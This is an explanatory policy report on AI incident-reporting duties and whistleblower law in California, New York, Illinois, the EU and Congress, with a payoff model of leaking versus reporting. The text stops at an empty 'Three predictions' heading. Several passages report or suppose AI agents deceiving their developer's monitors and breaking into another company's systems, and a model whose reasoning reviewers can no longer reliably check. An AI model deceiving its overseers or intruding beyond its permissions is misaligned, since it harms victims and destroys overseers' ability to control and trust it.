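The code defines a reportable incident much more broadly than the state laws do (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025).

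European officials should therefore learn more than Californian ones. The European public may learn less than the Californian public, because a company need only publish summaries of its framework and model reports as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. If a new model is at least as safe as an earlier comparable one, the company may not have to publish a summary.

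Companies that sign the code are also expected to guard against "insider threats", which include disgruntled employees as well as spies. They are therefore meant to tighten security against their own staff while disclosing more to the AI Office. If leaks from signatories fell, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

### The federal position

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The White House has an accord with AI companies, but it is voluntary, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. However, a developer that falsely claimed in public to be keeping a commitment on catastrophic risk could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

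Much of the federal debate concerns pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes recent attempts to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December an executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws.

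None of these steps is a statute, and EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Commission, acting alone, can override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration has had more success stopping a bill before it became law. A Utah proposal would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 a White House office told a state senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it later died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

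In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers above the same computing threshold as SB 53. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would block "new substantive obligations" at state level on how developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the act would also block duties already in force, such as California's.

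Those three areas do not include whistleblower protection, so under that wording Congress could remove a state's disclosure duties and leave its employee protections in place. Employees could still lawfully report to the authorities, but they would have fewer published commitments to check the company's conduct against.

On 19 November Trahan outlined a different version, which would set a federal minimum and keep more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Under this version, someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. That is easy for deadlines, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days, but harder when one law requires a detailed report that only officials read and another requires a short public one.

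The technology industry's main argument for a single standard is cost. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel in December that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. This may be true of AI laws in general, but it is a weaker argument against laws like SB 53, which place most of their duties on companies with revenue above $500 million.

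Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think it is unclear what the new majorities will do about AI, and suggest that the states may move faster. For now, an insider at an American developer has to look to state law for any duty on the company to report catastrophic risk.

### What a company must tell investors

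Securities law also requires a developer that wants to sell shares to the American public to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The statement must describe the company's business and the main risks of investing in it. The company can submit drafts confidentially, but it must make the filing public at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings at which it markets the shares. Investors can sue over material misstatements and omissions, which gives the company a reason to mention serious dangers.

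A company has to include what a reasonable investor would think important. This standard can reveal facts that SB 53 would not. An attack by a company's agents that costs a customer $20 million, for example, might be too small to count as a critical safety incident but large enough to matter to shareholders. The standard can also leave out details that matter for safety. Weak monitoring of an internal model may greatly worry safety staff, yet appear in the filing only as an accurate but general warning that the company's models may behave in unexpected ways, with no mention of the test result that prompted the warning.

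Under a rule the Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers attacks that endanger the company's own systems or data. If a developer's agents broke into another business, the victim would be more likely than the developer to have to file, and only if the victim was listed. A developer preparing to list generally has no such deadline, though leaving a serious incident out of its registration statement could expose it to lawsuits later.

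### Would the laws have covered the 2026 break-ins?

Ziosi and colleagues write that, in the year after SB 53 passed, AI models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The best test of the law is the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, six months after SB 53 took effect.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks by agents acting without meaningful human oversight, but it also requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. Unless the break-in did far more harm than anyone has reported, it was not a critical safety incident on that ground.

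The item on deception is harder to judge. OpenAI had to report if the agents deceived it to get around its controls, and did so in a way that showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The exception for tests covers only those designed to bring out deception, so an agent that deceived its developer during a test of some other skill could still trigger the duty. To settle the question, someone would have to read the agents' logs and written reasoning, as OpenAI's researchers and METR did.

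The public has no official way to learn whether OpenAI thought the incident reportable. Any report the company filed is exempt from release under the Public Records Act, so a records request would not reveal whether one exists. The first annual summary, due from January 2027, will give totals without names. An employee who knew the answer could still tell a reporter.

New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. They set a shorter deadline but define incidents in the same way, so the same question would have arisen. The European code would have been clearer. It names cyberattacks as a kind of serious cybersecurity breach, sets no minimum number of casualties, and gives a signatory five days to report after learning of its model's involvement. But OpenAI could have argued that an unreleased model was outside the Act, whose duties apply to models on the European market. The break-in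 also came before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August.

All four sets of rules on incident reports name only public authorities as recipients, so none requires a developer to tell the victim. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, or a contract between the developer and the victim may require notice. A victim that detects an intrusion can also publish what it knows without waiting for the developer. But a business that doesn't notice an agent in its systems could remain unaware of it even after the developer has reported the incident to the authorities.

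A hypothetical case shows how long the public might wait. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer's agents deceive its monitoring system and break into another company, and the incident meets every law's definition. On 5 March an engineer finds logs that give good reason to blame the agents, and on 12 March an internal inquiry confirms it. Reports would be due to New York and Illinois by 8 March, to the AI Office by 10 March, and to California by 20 March, or by 27 March if the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the inquiry ended. The incident could then appear, unnamed, in New York's and California's annual figures around January 2028, and in Illinois's a year later.

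The engineer has little reason to leak if she only wants officials to know, because they would hear within days or weeks. If she wants customers or the victim to know, under the law they would get only a statistic, after about ten months. Before then, the news would have to come from the developer, the victim, an official or a leak.

Congress could shorten that wait. Senator Blumenthal's letter in September and the House Democrats' letter in October could only ask OpenAI for answers. Once Democrats control committees in January, they can use subpoenas to compel a company to produce documents, and can publish what they obtain. Lau and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey as saying that someone would have to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for the subpoenas. A subpoena could cover the assessments and logs that SB 53 allows a company to summarise in private. But a committee has to know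 what to ask for, and it may need an insider to tell it about an incident that nobody has made public.

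## What can an AI company employee lawfully report, and to whom?

An employee in California who told a congressional committee about a hidden incident might have no protection under SB 53. The law protects reports to a "federal authority" but doesn't define the term. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, warns that the term may not include members of Congress. Whistleblower laws protect an employee only if they cover her job, her belief meets the legal standard, and the person she tells is an approved recipient.

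### Who SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 gives its main protections to a "covered employee", defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This definition covers an engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities but not someone who maintains the billing system. For many other staff, it is less clear whether the definition applies.

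The rules on employee reports define an incident slightly more broadly than the rules on company reports, because they also count a theft of model weights that causes only loss of property. LawAI points out that a broad reading could therefore make anyone with some responsibility for information security a covered employee, which might include a large share of the staff. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide which reading applies.

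Contractors have no protection under SB 53, although companies often use them to test models for safety. Lawmakers removed them from the bill's protections, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. A contractor who works full time for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee, according to LawAI. Outside evaluators are also unprotected, even if they are helping a government investigation.

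### What a covered employee has to believe

To be protected, a covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows either that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's disclosure rules. She is still protected if that reasonable belief turns out to be wrong.

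The danger test is hard to apply. LawAI notes that hundreds of deaths at different times might not qualify, because the threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured applies to a single incident. A cyberattack that a model carries out at a person's direction doesn't qualify either, however much harm it does, because the definition covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The law also sets no probability at which a risk becomes serious enough. An engineer who sees a 1-in-200 chance of a disaster that injures thousands would have to guess how a court would treat her estimate.

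The second test is often easier because an employee can compare what the company published with what it did, without estimating how many people could die.

She could also report that the company had missed the deadline for reporting an incident to the state. But company reports are confidential, so she may not know whether it filed one. LawAI argues that this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, since otherwise worried employees may complain to the Attorney General unnecessarily. Staff who know officials have the facts may also have less reason to go to a journalist.

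### Whom she may tell

A covered employee may report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct it. She can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, is not among these recipients. Members of the public can report incidents to the Office, but it does not have to review those reports.

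SB 53 does not protect disclosures to anyone outside the government and the company, even when the danger is imminent. A company may not use a policy or contract to block disclosures the law does protect. An agreement like OpenAI's 2024 exit contract therefore could not lawfully stop a covered employee from reporting to the Attorney General, but SB 53 would not prevent it from restricting what she told the press.

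Frontier developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either by posting a permanent notice in the workplace or by sending a written notice each year that every covered employee acknowledges. A company that sends yearly notices has to decide which employees it considers covered, so an employee may learn whether she is one of them before she has anything to report.

### The anonymous internal channel

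Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update whoever made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

A monthly update could matter a lot to someone deciding whether to go to a reporter, because people easily mistake silence for inaction. The quarterly rule also makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a complaint, though neither rule requires the company to fix the problem.

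An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to have a claim under SB 53 if the company retaliates. LawAI points out that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly and still have no such claim if the company identified her. Identifying her may be easy if, for example, six people ran a test and her anonymous report quotes its raw results. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to find out who wrote the report.

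The process must be "reasonable", but the law does not specify who should run it. LawAI worries that staff would hesitate to use a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of the complaint.

It is also not always clear which companies must have a channel. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only one large frontier developer from public information, OpenAI. The number has probably grown as companies have trained larger models, but whether a company qualifies depends on computing figures that developers do not always publish.

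### What happens if the company retaliates

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even if she had not made the report.

She can also ask the court for a temporary order, such as one that stops a dismissal while the case continues. The court must consider whether the company's action would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees. But the company can dismiss her for unrelated conduct. A breach of its rules on messaging apps, like the one in dispute in the October 2026 dismissals, might give it a lawful reason.

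The fines for violating whistleblower protections are small. According to LawAI, California's Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that. A lawsuit could cost it much more, so the threat of being sued is probably the stronger deterrent.

Retaliation is hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns played no part. SB 53 was already in force, but concerns about child safety would not usually meet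 its definition of catastrophic risk, so she might not have been able to use its rules on proof even if her account is right.

### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry and job. According to LawAI, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of the law. She may report that information to any government or law enforcement agency, to her manager, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the violation. The law also protects her if she gives information to a public body holding an inquiry.

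But it leaves out contractors and does not protect warnings about something dangerous but legal, a gap that the "Right to Warn" letter criticized in 2024. New York's general law is broader on both points, according to LawAI. It extends beyond employees and protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the danger does not threaten dozens of people.

SB 53 made California's general whistleblower law more useful at AI companies by creating new violations to report. For example, a false claim about a model's test results in a published safety report might not have broken any law before 2026. Now a marketing manager who notices such a claim can report it to any state agency, including the Office of Emergency Services, even though she is probably not a covered employee under SB 53.

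### Does SB 53 protect enough people?

Critics of SB 53 say it protects too few people and sets too high a threshold of harm for protected reports. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* welcomes the law's notices and internal channels, but argues that its limits could deter employees with reasonable concerns. Uncertainty about who is covered may deter employees as much as the limits do, because a software engineer who isn't sure whether she is a covered employee has to risk her career to find out.

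One advantage of the law, according to LawAI, is that it limits protection to the people responsible for managing these risks, who are best placed to judge them and so should make better-informed reports. That is a reasonable argument for giving safety staff a special channel. It is weaker as a reason to leave their colleagues unprotected, because a contractor who runs a dangerous-capability test may know more about the result than the employee who commissioned it.

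The stronger defence of SB 53 is that it greatly increases what people can report. A company now breaks the law if it ignores its own safety framework, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident. Any employee can report such a violation under the general law, and covered employees can also report some dangers that break no law.

However, what an employee can report depends largely on what her company chooses to publish. The more detailed a developer's framework is, the more commitments an employee can catch it breaking. LawAI also doubts that the recipients of a report can do much about a danger that breaks no law. It finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An employee may therefore be safe from retaliation but see nothing change, in which case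 she would still have a motive to leak.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect more people than SB 53 and let them report more. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

The draft of the U.S. Senate bill that Grassley's office published protects employees who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. The second is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties. A breach of SB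 53, which is a state law, would count as an AI violation only if the employee could also show a federal breach or a failure to respond to such a danger.

Under the bill, an employee could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or someone else working for the company with the authority to deal with the problem. The bill would also protect her if she testified in an official investigation. Like SB 53, it does not list journalists or the public as recipients.

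Under the proposed federal AI whistleblower bill, an employee who faced retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. No employment contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill does not offer whistleblowers a financial reward, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme.

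The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. A group of 22 organisations wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*).

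Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500, which does not say whether anyone objected to it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that in September Senator Rand Paul stopped an attempt to fast-track a different bill, which would require emergency shutdown switches. He said that Congress should understand the technology better first. This does not show that he also blocked Grassley's bill.

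If both houses don't pass S. 1792 before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to introduce it again. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Bernie Sanders is likely to become chairman of the committee that received the bill. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator and has since won a seat in the House of Representatives, plans to pursue AI whistleblower protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These protections also have Republican support, so they could survive the change in party control.

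### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects people who report breaches of EU law in specified fields. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. Each member state applies the Directive through its own national law, so procedures and penalties vary.

The Directive protects contractors, trainees, job applicants, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work because of the report. LawAI notes that SB 53, by contrast, does not protect family members, and that in the San Francisco Bay Area both spouses often work in AI.

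The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach. A breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without directly violating it, so she may be able to report a company that exploits a loophole. She can report within the company or directly to an authority.

One such authority is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an encrypted online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can file reports, receive updates and answer the Office's questions without giving their names. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not require the Attorney General's channel to offer anonymity.

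The Directive also protects disclosure to the public, including through the press, in some circumstances:

- She has already reported to an authority, either directly or after trying the company, and it has not taken appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months, or six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
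- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or would probably not work, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

A person who meets these conditions does not break a confidentiality agreement by speaking out, as long as she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The first condition gives her a reason to try an official channel before the press, because an inadequate response makes a later public disclosure lawful. SB 53, California's general law and S. 1792 have no similar provision for going public after an inadequate response.

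An American employee cannot count on protection under EU countries' employment rules. Someone in San Francisco could send the EU's AI Office a report about a model sold in Europe, but she might struggle to enforce those rules against a Californian employer.

### One concern under each law

Whether an employee can lawfully report a concern depends heavily on who receives it, as a hypothetical case shows. A researcher at a large frontier developer tests whether people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. Reviewers caught 92 of 100 planted violations with the previous model, but they catch only 31 with the new one. She concludes that the company can no longer monitor the model's reasoning reliably. No law specifically forbids releasing or using such a model. She wants to send her results to an independent evaluator.

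Under SB 53 she is almost certainly a covered employee, because her job is to look for the kind of deception that can count as a critical safety incident. Her belief is less certain to qualify, because poor monitoring is the loss of a safeguard and she needs to connect it to a specific danger. She could do that if, say, the model can carry out major cyberattacks by itself and managers are about to give it internet access with no other effective check. She would also have a good case if the company had promised in its framework that reviewers could monitor the model's reasoning, since breaking that promise would violate SB 53.

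Without such a promise, California's general law would not help her, because she has no violation to report. S. 1792 would be easier to satisfy than SB 53, because she would need a reasonable belief that the company was failing to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, but would not need to believe that more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured.

If she worked in the company's Paris office, she could point to the AI Act. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so poor monitoring might breach this general duty even though no rule mentions monitoring. But if the company used the model only internally, it could argue that the Act did not apply.

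The table assumes that she meets each law's test for what she believes.

| Law | Her manager | A public authority | An independent evaluator | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protected | Protected if she tells the Attorney General or a federal authority | Not protected | Not protected |
| California's general law | Protected | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| S. 1792, if Congress passed it | Protected | Protected, including members of Congress | Probably not protected | Not protected |
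| EU Directive | Protected | Protected, including the AI Office | Not protected in most cases | Protected if she meets the conditions for public disclosure |

The evaluator may be the person best able to understand the employee's results, but none of these laws clearly protects the employee for sharing them with the evaluator. There are two possible exceptions. S. 1792 would protect a report to someone "working for the employer" who has the authority to address the problem. An evaluator under contract might fit that description, though less comfortably if its organisation insists on being independent. The EU Directive lets a company hire an outside body to run its internal reporting channel. If the company had hired the evaluator to do this, telling the evaluator would count as an internal report.

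The company could also give an employee permission to disclose information, in which case she would not be leaking. But permission is weaker than legal protection, because the company can withdraw it or later disagree about what it allowed.

She could instead take the results to the Attorney General and hope that the state consults an expert. SB 53 lets the Attorney General pass her report to other parts of government, but does not mention outside evaluators. LawAI argues that the state needs specialist help to assess such reports. If the state had that help, she would have less need to approach an evaluator herself.

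### Figures on the use of these channels

The Attorney General's yearly figures on covered employees' reports, due from January 2027, will cover only reports that the office has reviewed. They need not include reports to managers, anonymous internal reports or reports to federal authorities. SB 53 does not require companies to publish how often staff use their internal channels, although directors and officers will see the internal reports every quarter.

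A low figure could therefore mean that staff had few concerns, resolved them inside the company, or did not trust any of the channels. The figures may also leave out reports made under the general law by people who are not covered employees, such as a marketing manager who reports a false statement.

There is no data on the use of S. 1792 because it is not in force. Under the EU Directive, member states are to send the Commission yearly figures on reports to their authorities if they hold those figures centrally, but they do not have to count reports about AI separately.

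## How could a disclosure duty change an insider's decision to leak?

There are hardly any figures yet on how AI company staff use these channels, so this section starts with one person's choice. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of that choice. When an organisation goes wrong, its members can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, and they are more willing to stay and argue if they think it might work.

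Whistleblowing is a form of voice, and so is a leak meant to stop something dangerous, though the leaker speaks to outsiders without permission. People can also combine exit with voice, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic and warned the public. Hirschman first assumed that people lose nothing by leaving, but ten years later he argued that this is not always true (Hirschman, 1980). OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements, for example, made it expensive to leave and stay free to criticise the company.

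### A simple model

Suppose an employee has found a dangerous problem and has to decide whom to tell, if anyone. For each route she could use to tell someone, let p be the chance that it gets the problem fixed and V the value she puts on that. Let q be the chance that the company punishes her, lawfully or not, and C the harm the punishment would do her. The route is then worth pV − qC to her, and silence is worth 0. She picks whichever option is worth most. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020), a game-theoretic model of leaking, uses the same kind of rule. Its insider leaks only if she expects to do better than the 0 she gets by staying silent.

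All the numbers below are invented. The employee puts V at 100 and C at 40.

| What she does | p | q | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks to a reporter | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Reports to a regulator, with no legal protection | 0.25 | 0.2 | 25 − 8 = 17 |
| Reports to a regulator, with legal protection | 0.25 | 0.05 | 25 − 2 = 23 |
| Reports, with legal protection, to a regulator that rarely acts | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

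Without legal protection, the insider leaks, because leaking is worth 20 to her and reporting to the regulator is worth only 17. Protection raises the value of reporting to 23, so she reports instead. But if the regulator rarely acts, reporting is worth only 8 and she goes back to leaking. Even if the law removed all risk of retaliation, she would report only if the regulator had more than a 20% chance of fixing the problem.

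Her colleagues may care more or less than she does. With the first regulator and no protection, employees whose V is below 32 stay silent, those between 32 and 80 report, and those above 80 leak. With protection, those below 8 stay silent, those between 8 and 120 report, and those above 120 leak. Protection therefore stops leaks only by employees whose V is between 80 and 120, and it also brings reports from those between 8 and 32, who would otherwise have stayed silent. So a large rise in reports need not mean a large fall in leaks. The most alarmed employees are the hardest to divert from leaking, because they care much more about p than about q.

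Money may matter to people with a low V. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes evidence that material rewards have more influence when misconduct seems minor and people feel no inner motivation to report it. A reward would bring in more reports from these people, but few of them would have leaked without it.

For a leak, p depends on several people. In *Snitches Get Stitches*, Alice needs an intermediary who trusts her, and her payoff then depends on whether others support her and how a second player, Tom, responds. If a reporter has an 80% chance of believing the employee, and a published story has a 50% chance of getting the problem fixed, p is 0.4, as in the table. Anything that helps the reporter check the employee's story raises the value of leaking.

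### Reporting first and leaking later

The employee can also try one route and then another. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a scholar's model in which employees report internally first, but if the company does not respond, "it becomes reasonable for an employee to step outside the organization." The EU Whistleblower Directive similarly protects some public disclosures after an authority has failed to act.

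Suppose she reports to the regulator that rarely acts. The report is worth 8, and there is a 90% chance that she will still want to leak afterwards. If the later leak is still worth 20, reporting first is worth 8 + 0.9 × 20 = 26, compared with 20 for leaking at once. But her report may make her the obvious suspect. If that raises q for the leak to 0.8, the leak is worth only 8 and the two steps together are worth about 15, so she would do better to leak immediately without reporting first.

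Martin (2015), in *Strategy for public interest leaking*, argues for anonymous leaking on the grounds that open whistleblowing brings reprisals, gives managers time to hide evidence, and delays the public awareness that is often the only thing that can force a change. His argument is strongest when managers control the only copy of the evidence, and weaker when a regulator can demand the records or the employee can report without revealing her name.

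Martin (2025) describes the case of Richard Boyle, an employee of the Australian Taxation Office. Boyle reported a practice internally, then to the tax ombudsman, and went to the media when neither acted. The office stopped the practice after the publicity, but it also fired him and took him to court, and his earlier reports through official channels didn't protect him. One case can't establish how often official channels fail, but employees who hear about it may lower their estimate of p.

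### Four effects of a duty on the company

Whistleblower protection mainly changes q for a report, whereas a disclosure duty changes what would happen if the employee did nothing. Her decision to leak depends on how much the leak would add to the chance of a fix.

A disclosure duty can reduce leaks most directly by making the company publish the problem, which may leave no secret to leak. Suppose publication gives the same 40% chance of a fix as a leak would. Leaking then doesn't raise the chance of a fix and is worth −20, so an insider who only wants the problem fixed wouldn't do it. But this works only if the insider expects the company to publish the fact that worries her, and to do so in time. The engineer in the earlier fictional case would still have something to leak, because the public summary could omit the details that troubled her.

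Any reasonable disclosure duty will let companies keep some secrets. The philosopher Sissela Bok, in a passage that Lee quotes in *Bok*, argues that people need some control over secrecy to protect their identity, plans, actions and property. She was writing about human autonomy, but a company also has plans and property to protect, and it could hardly compete if rivals could read its unreleased designs. But a design can be both a legitimate trade secret and what worries safety staff, as in the dispute over models that write down less of their reasoning.

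A company's confidential report to government has a more mixed effect, even if the employee knows about it. Suppose the report gives a 15% chance that officials will fix the problem without her help. A leak would raise this by 25 points, to 40%, so it is worth 25 − 20 = 5, down from 20. If she can give officials further details that raise the chance to 25%, her own report is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so she reports rather than leaks. But if the company has already told them everything she knows, her report adds nothing, and leaking is again her best option. Someone who wants to inform the public has almost as much reason to leak as before, and may have more if officials knew about the danger and did nothing.

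A published commitment gives staff a standard they can use to prove a breach. Under SB 53, an employee can show the Attorney General both the promise and the internal record that contradicts it. This should raise p for a report, but it also makes a leak easier for a journalist to check and more damaging to the company. If p rises to 0.4 for a report and 0.5 for a leak, the protected report is worth 38 and the leak 30, so the employee reports. If the regulator is weak and p for a report rises only from 0.1 to 0.15, the report is worth 13, so she leaks instead.

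The same commitment can also lead more people to leak. Without it, a colleague who puts V at 45 and distrusts regulators would not leak, because leaking is worth 18 − 20 = −2 to him. With the commitment, leaking is worth 22.5 − 20 = 2.5, so he goes to a reporter. But there may be fewer breaches to expose. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports whistleblower advocates' argument that companies monitor themselves more closely when they know someone could expose them.

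The duty may also lead the company to tighten its internal secrecy. Managers who must publish test results, or who fear that staff will compare the results with the framework, may let fewer people see them or write less down. This reduces leaks because fewer employees know anything worth leaking, and those who do are easier to identify. If q for a leak rises to 0.9, the leak is worth 4, less than a report to a regulator that rarely acts, so leaks would fall even though the official channel had not improved.

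This kind of secrecy also reduces useful reports, because an employee cannot tell the regulator about a problem she never hears about. Bok wrote in her 1982 book *Secrets*, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, that secret practices "tend to spread and invite abuse". If she is right, a company that hides more may end up with worse problems, and one well-placed employee could later leak a great deal at once.

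Publishing information and guarding it more tightly can both reduce leaks, but only publishing gives people the information they wanted. Confidential reports to officials reduce leaks by insiders who want officials to know, but do little to prevent other leaks. Published commitments can reduce or increase leaks, and are more likely to increase them where enforcement is weak.

### What the model leaves out

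Employees act on what they believe about p and q, and those beliefs may be wrong. *The Whistleblowing Paradox* (Ames and Jamal, 2026) describes a financial services firm that set up an anonymous reporting system with several channels, legal protections and executive backing. Eighteen months later staff still hardly used it, and an audit had found misconduct that someone should have reported much earlier. Ames and Jamal argue that the basic problem is human rather than technical. Their unnamed firm is more an illustration than evidence, but a channel that looks safe to lawyers may well look dangerous to an employee thinking of using it.

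The model also treats success and punishment as independent. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), which concerns Britain's National Health Service, instead assumes that a whistleblower is punished only if the recipient declines her report. On that assumption, a report with a 25% chance of success carries a 75% chance of punishment and is worth 25 − 30 = −5, even before counting the effort of making it. A weak regulator would then leave the problem in place and also expose the employee to punishment.

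Loyalty could change the result in either direction. A loyal employee may keep trying her manager long after going outside the company offers a better expected result, or she may leak because she thinks the company's leaders have betrayed its mission. An angry employee may value exposure even if it fixes nothing. Hirschman later accepted that the burden of speaking up can become a benefit when people find it fulfilling to take part in a cause. Such people would need much less legal protection before they spoke up, and submitting a confidential form might not satisfy them.

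Some researchers object to modelling the decision this way. Cailleba and Edelbloude (2023), in *Loyalty, Voice, Exit*, argue that Hirschman's scheme has turned ethical conduct into a protocol of actions and replaced individual values with pragmatic behaviour. Bok (1980), in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility*, describes whistleblowers as choosing between public and private good, whereas the model puts both on one scale. Someone who believes that silence would be wrong may speak out even when every route is worth less than 0 to her. This is a fair objection to using the model to predict one person's decision, but it matters less for a large group, as long as some members respond to risk and the chance of success.

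An employee worried about dangerous models would probably also consider the harm a leak could do. If she thinks her leak might help attackers and puts that harm at 10, the leak's value to her falls from 20 to 10, and even the unprotected report, at 17, is better. The model doesn't cover all leakers. Some sell secrets, and some act with their leaders' approval, as the law professor David Pozen has argued many US government leakers do.

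The largest omission is probably group action, such as the "Right to Warn" letter. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* models each colleague as deciding separately whether to support the whistleblower. Backing a successful report benefits her more when the wrongdoing is more severe. She weighs that benefit against the time and visibility involved, the damage to her reputation if the report fails, and the risk that giving evidence will draw attention to her own part in the problem. This last risk could be high in a safety team whose members all approved the same test. If enough of them come forward together, they are easier to believe and may be harder to punish, but each may wait for someone else to go first.

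### Three predictions

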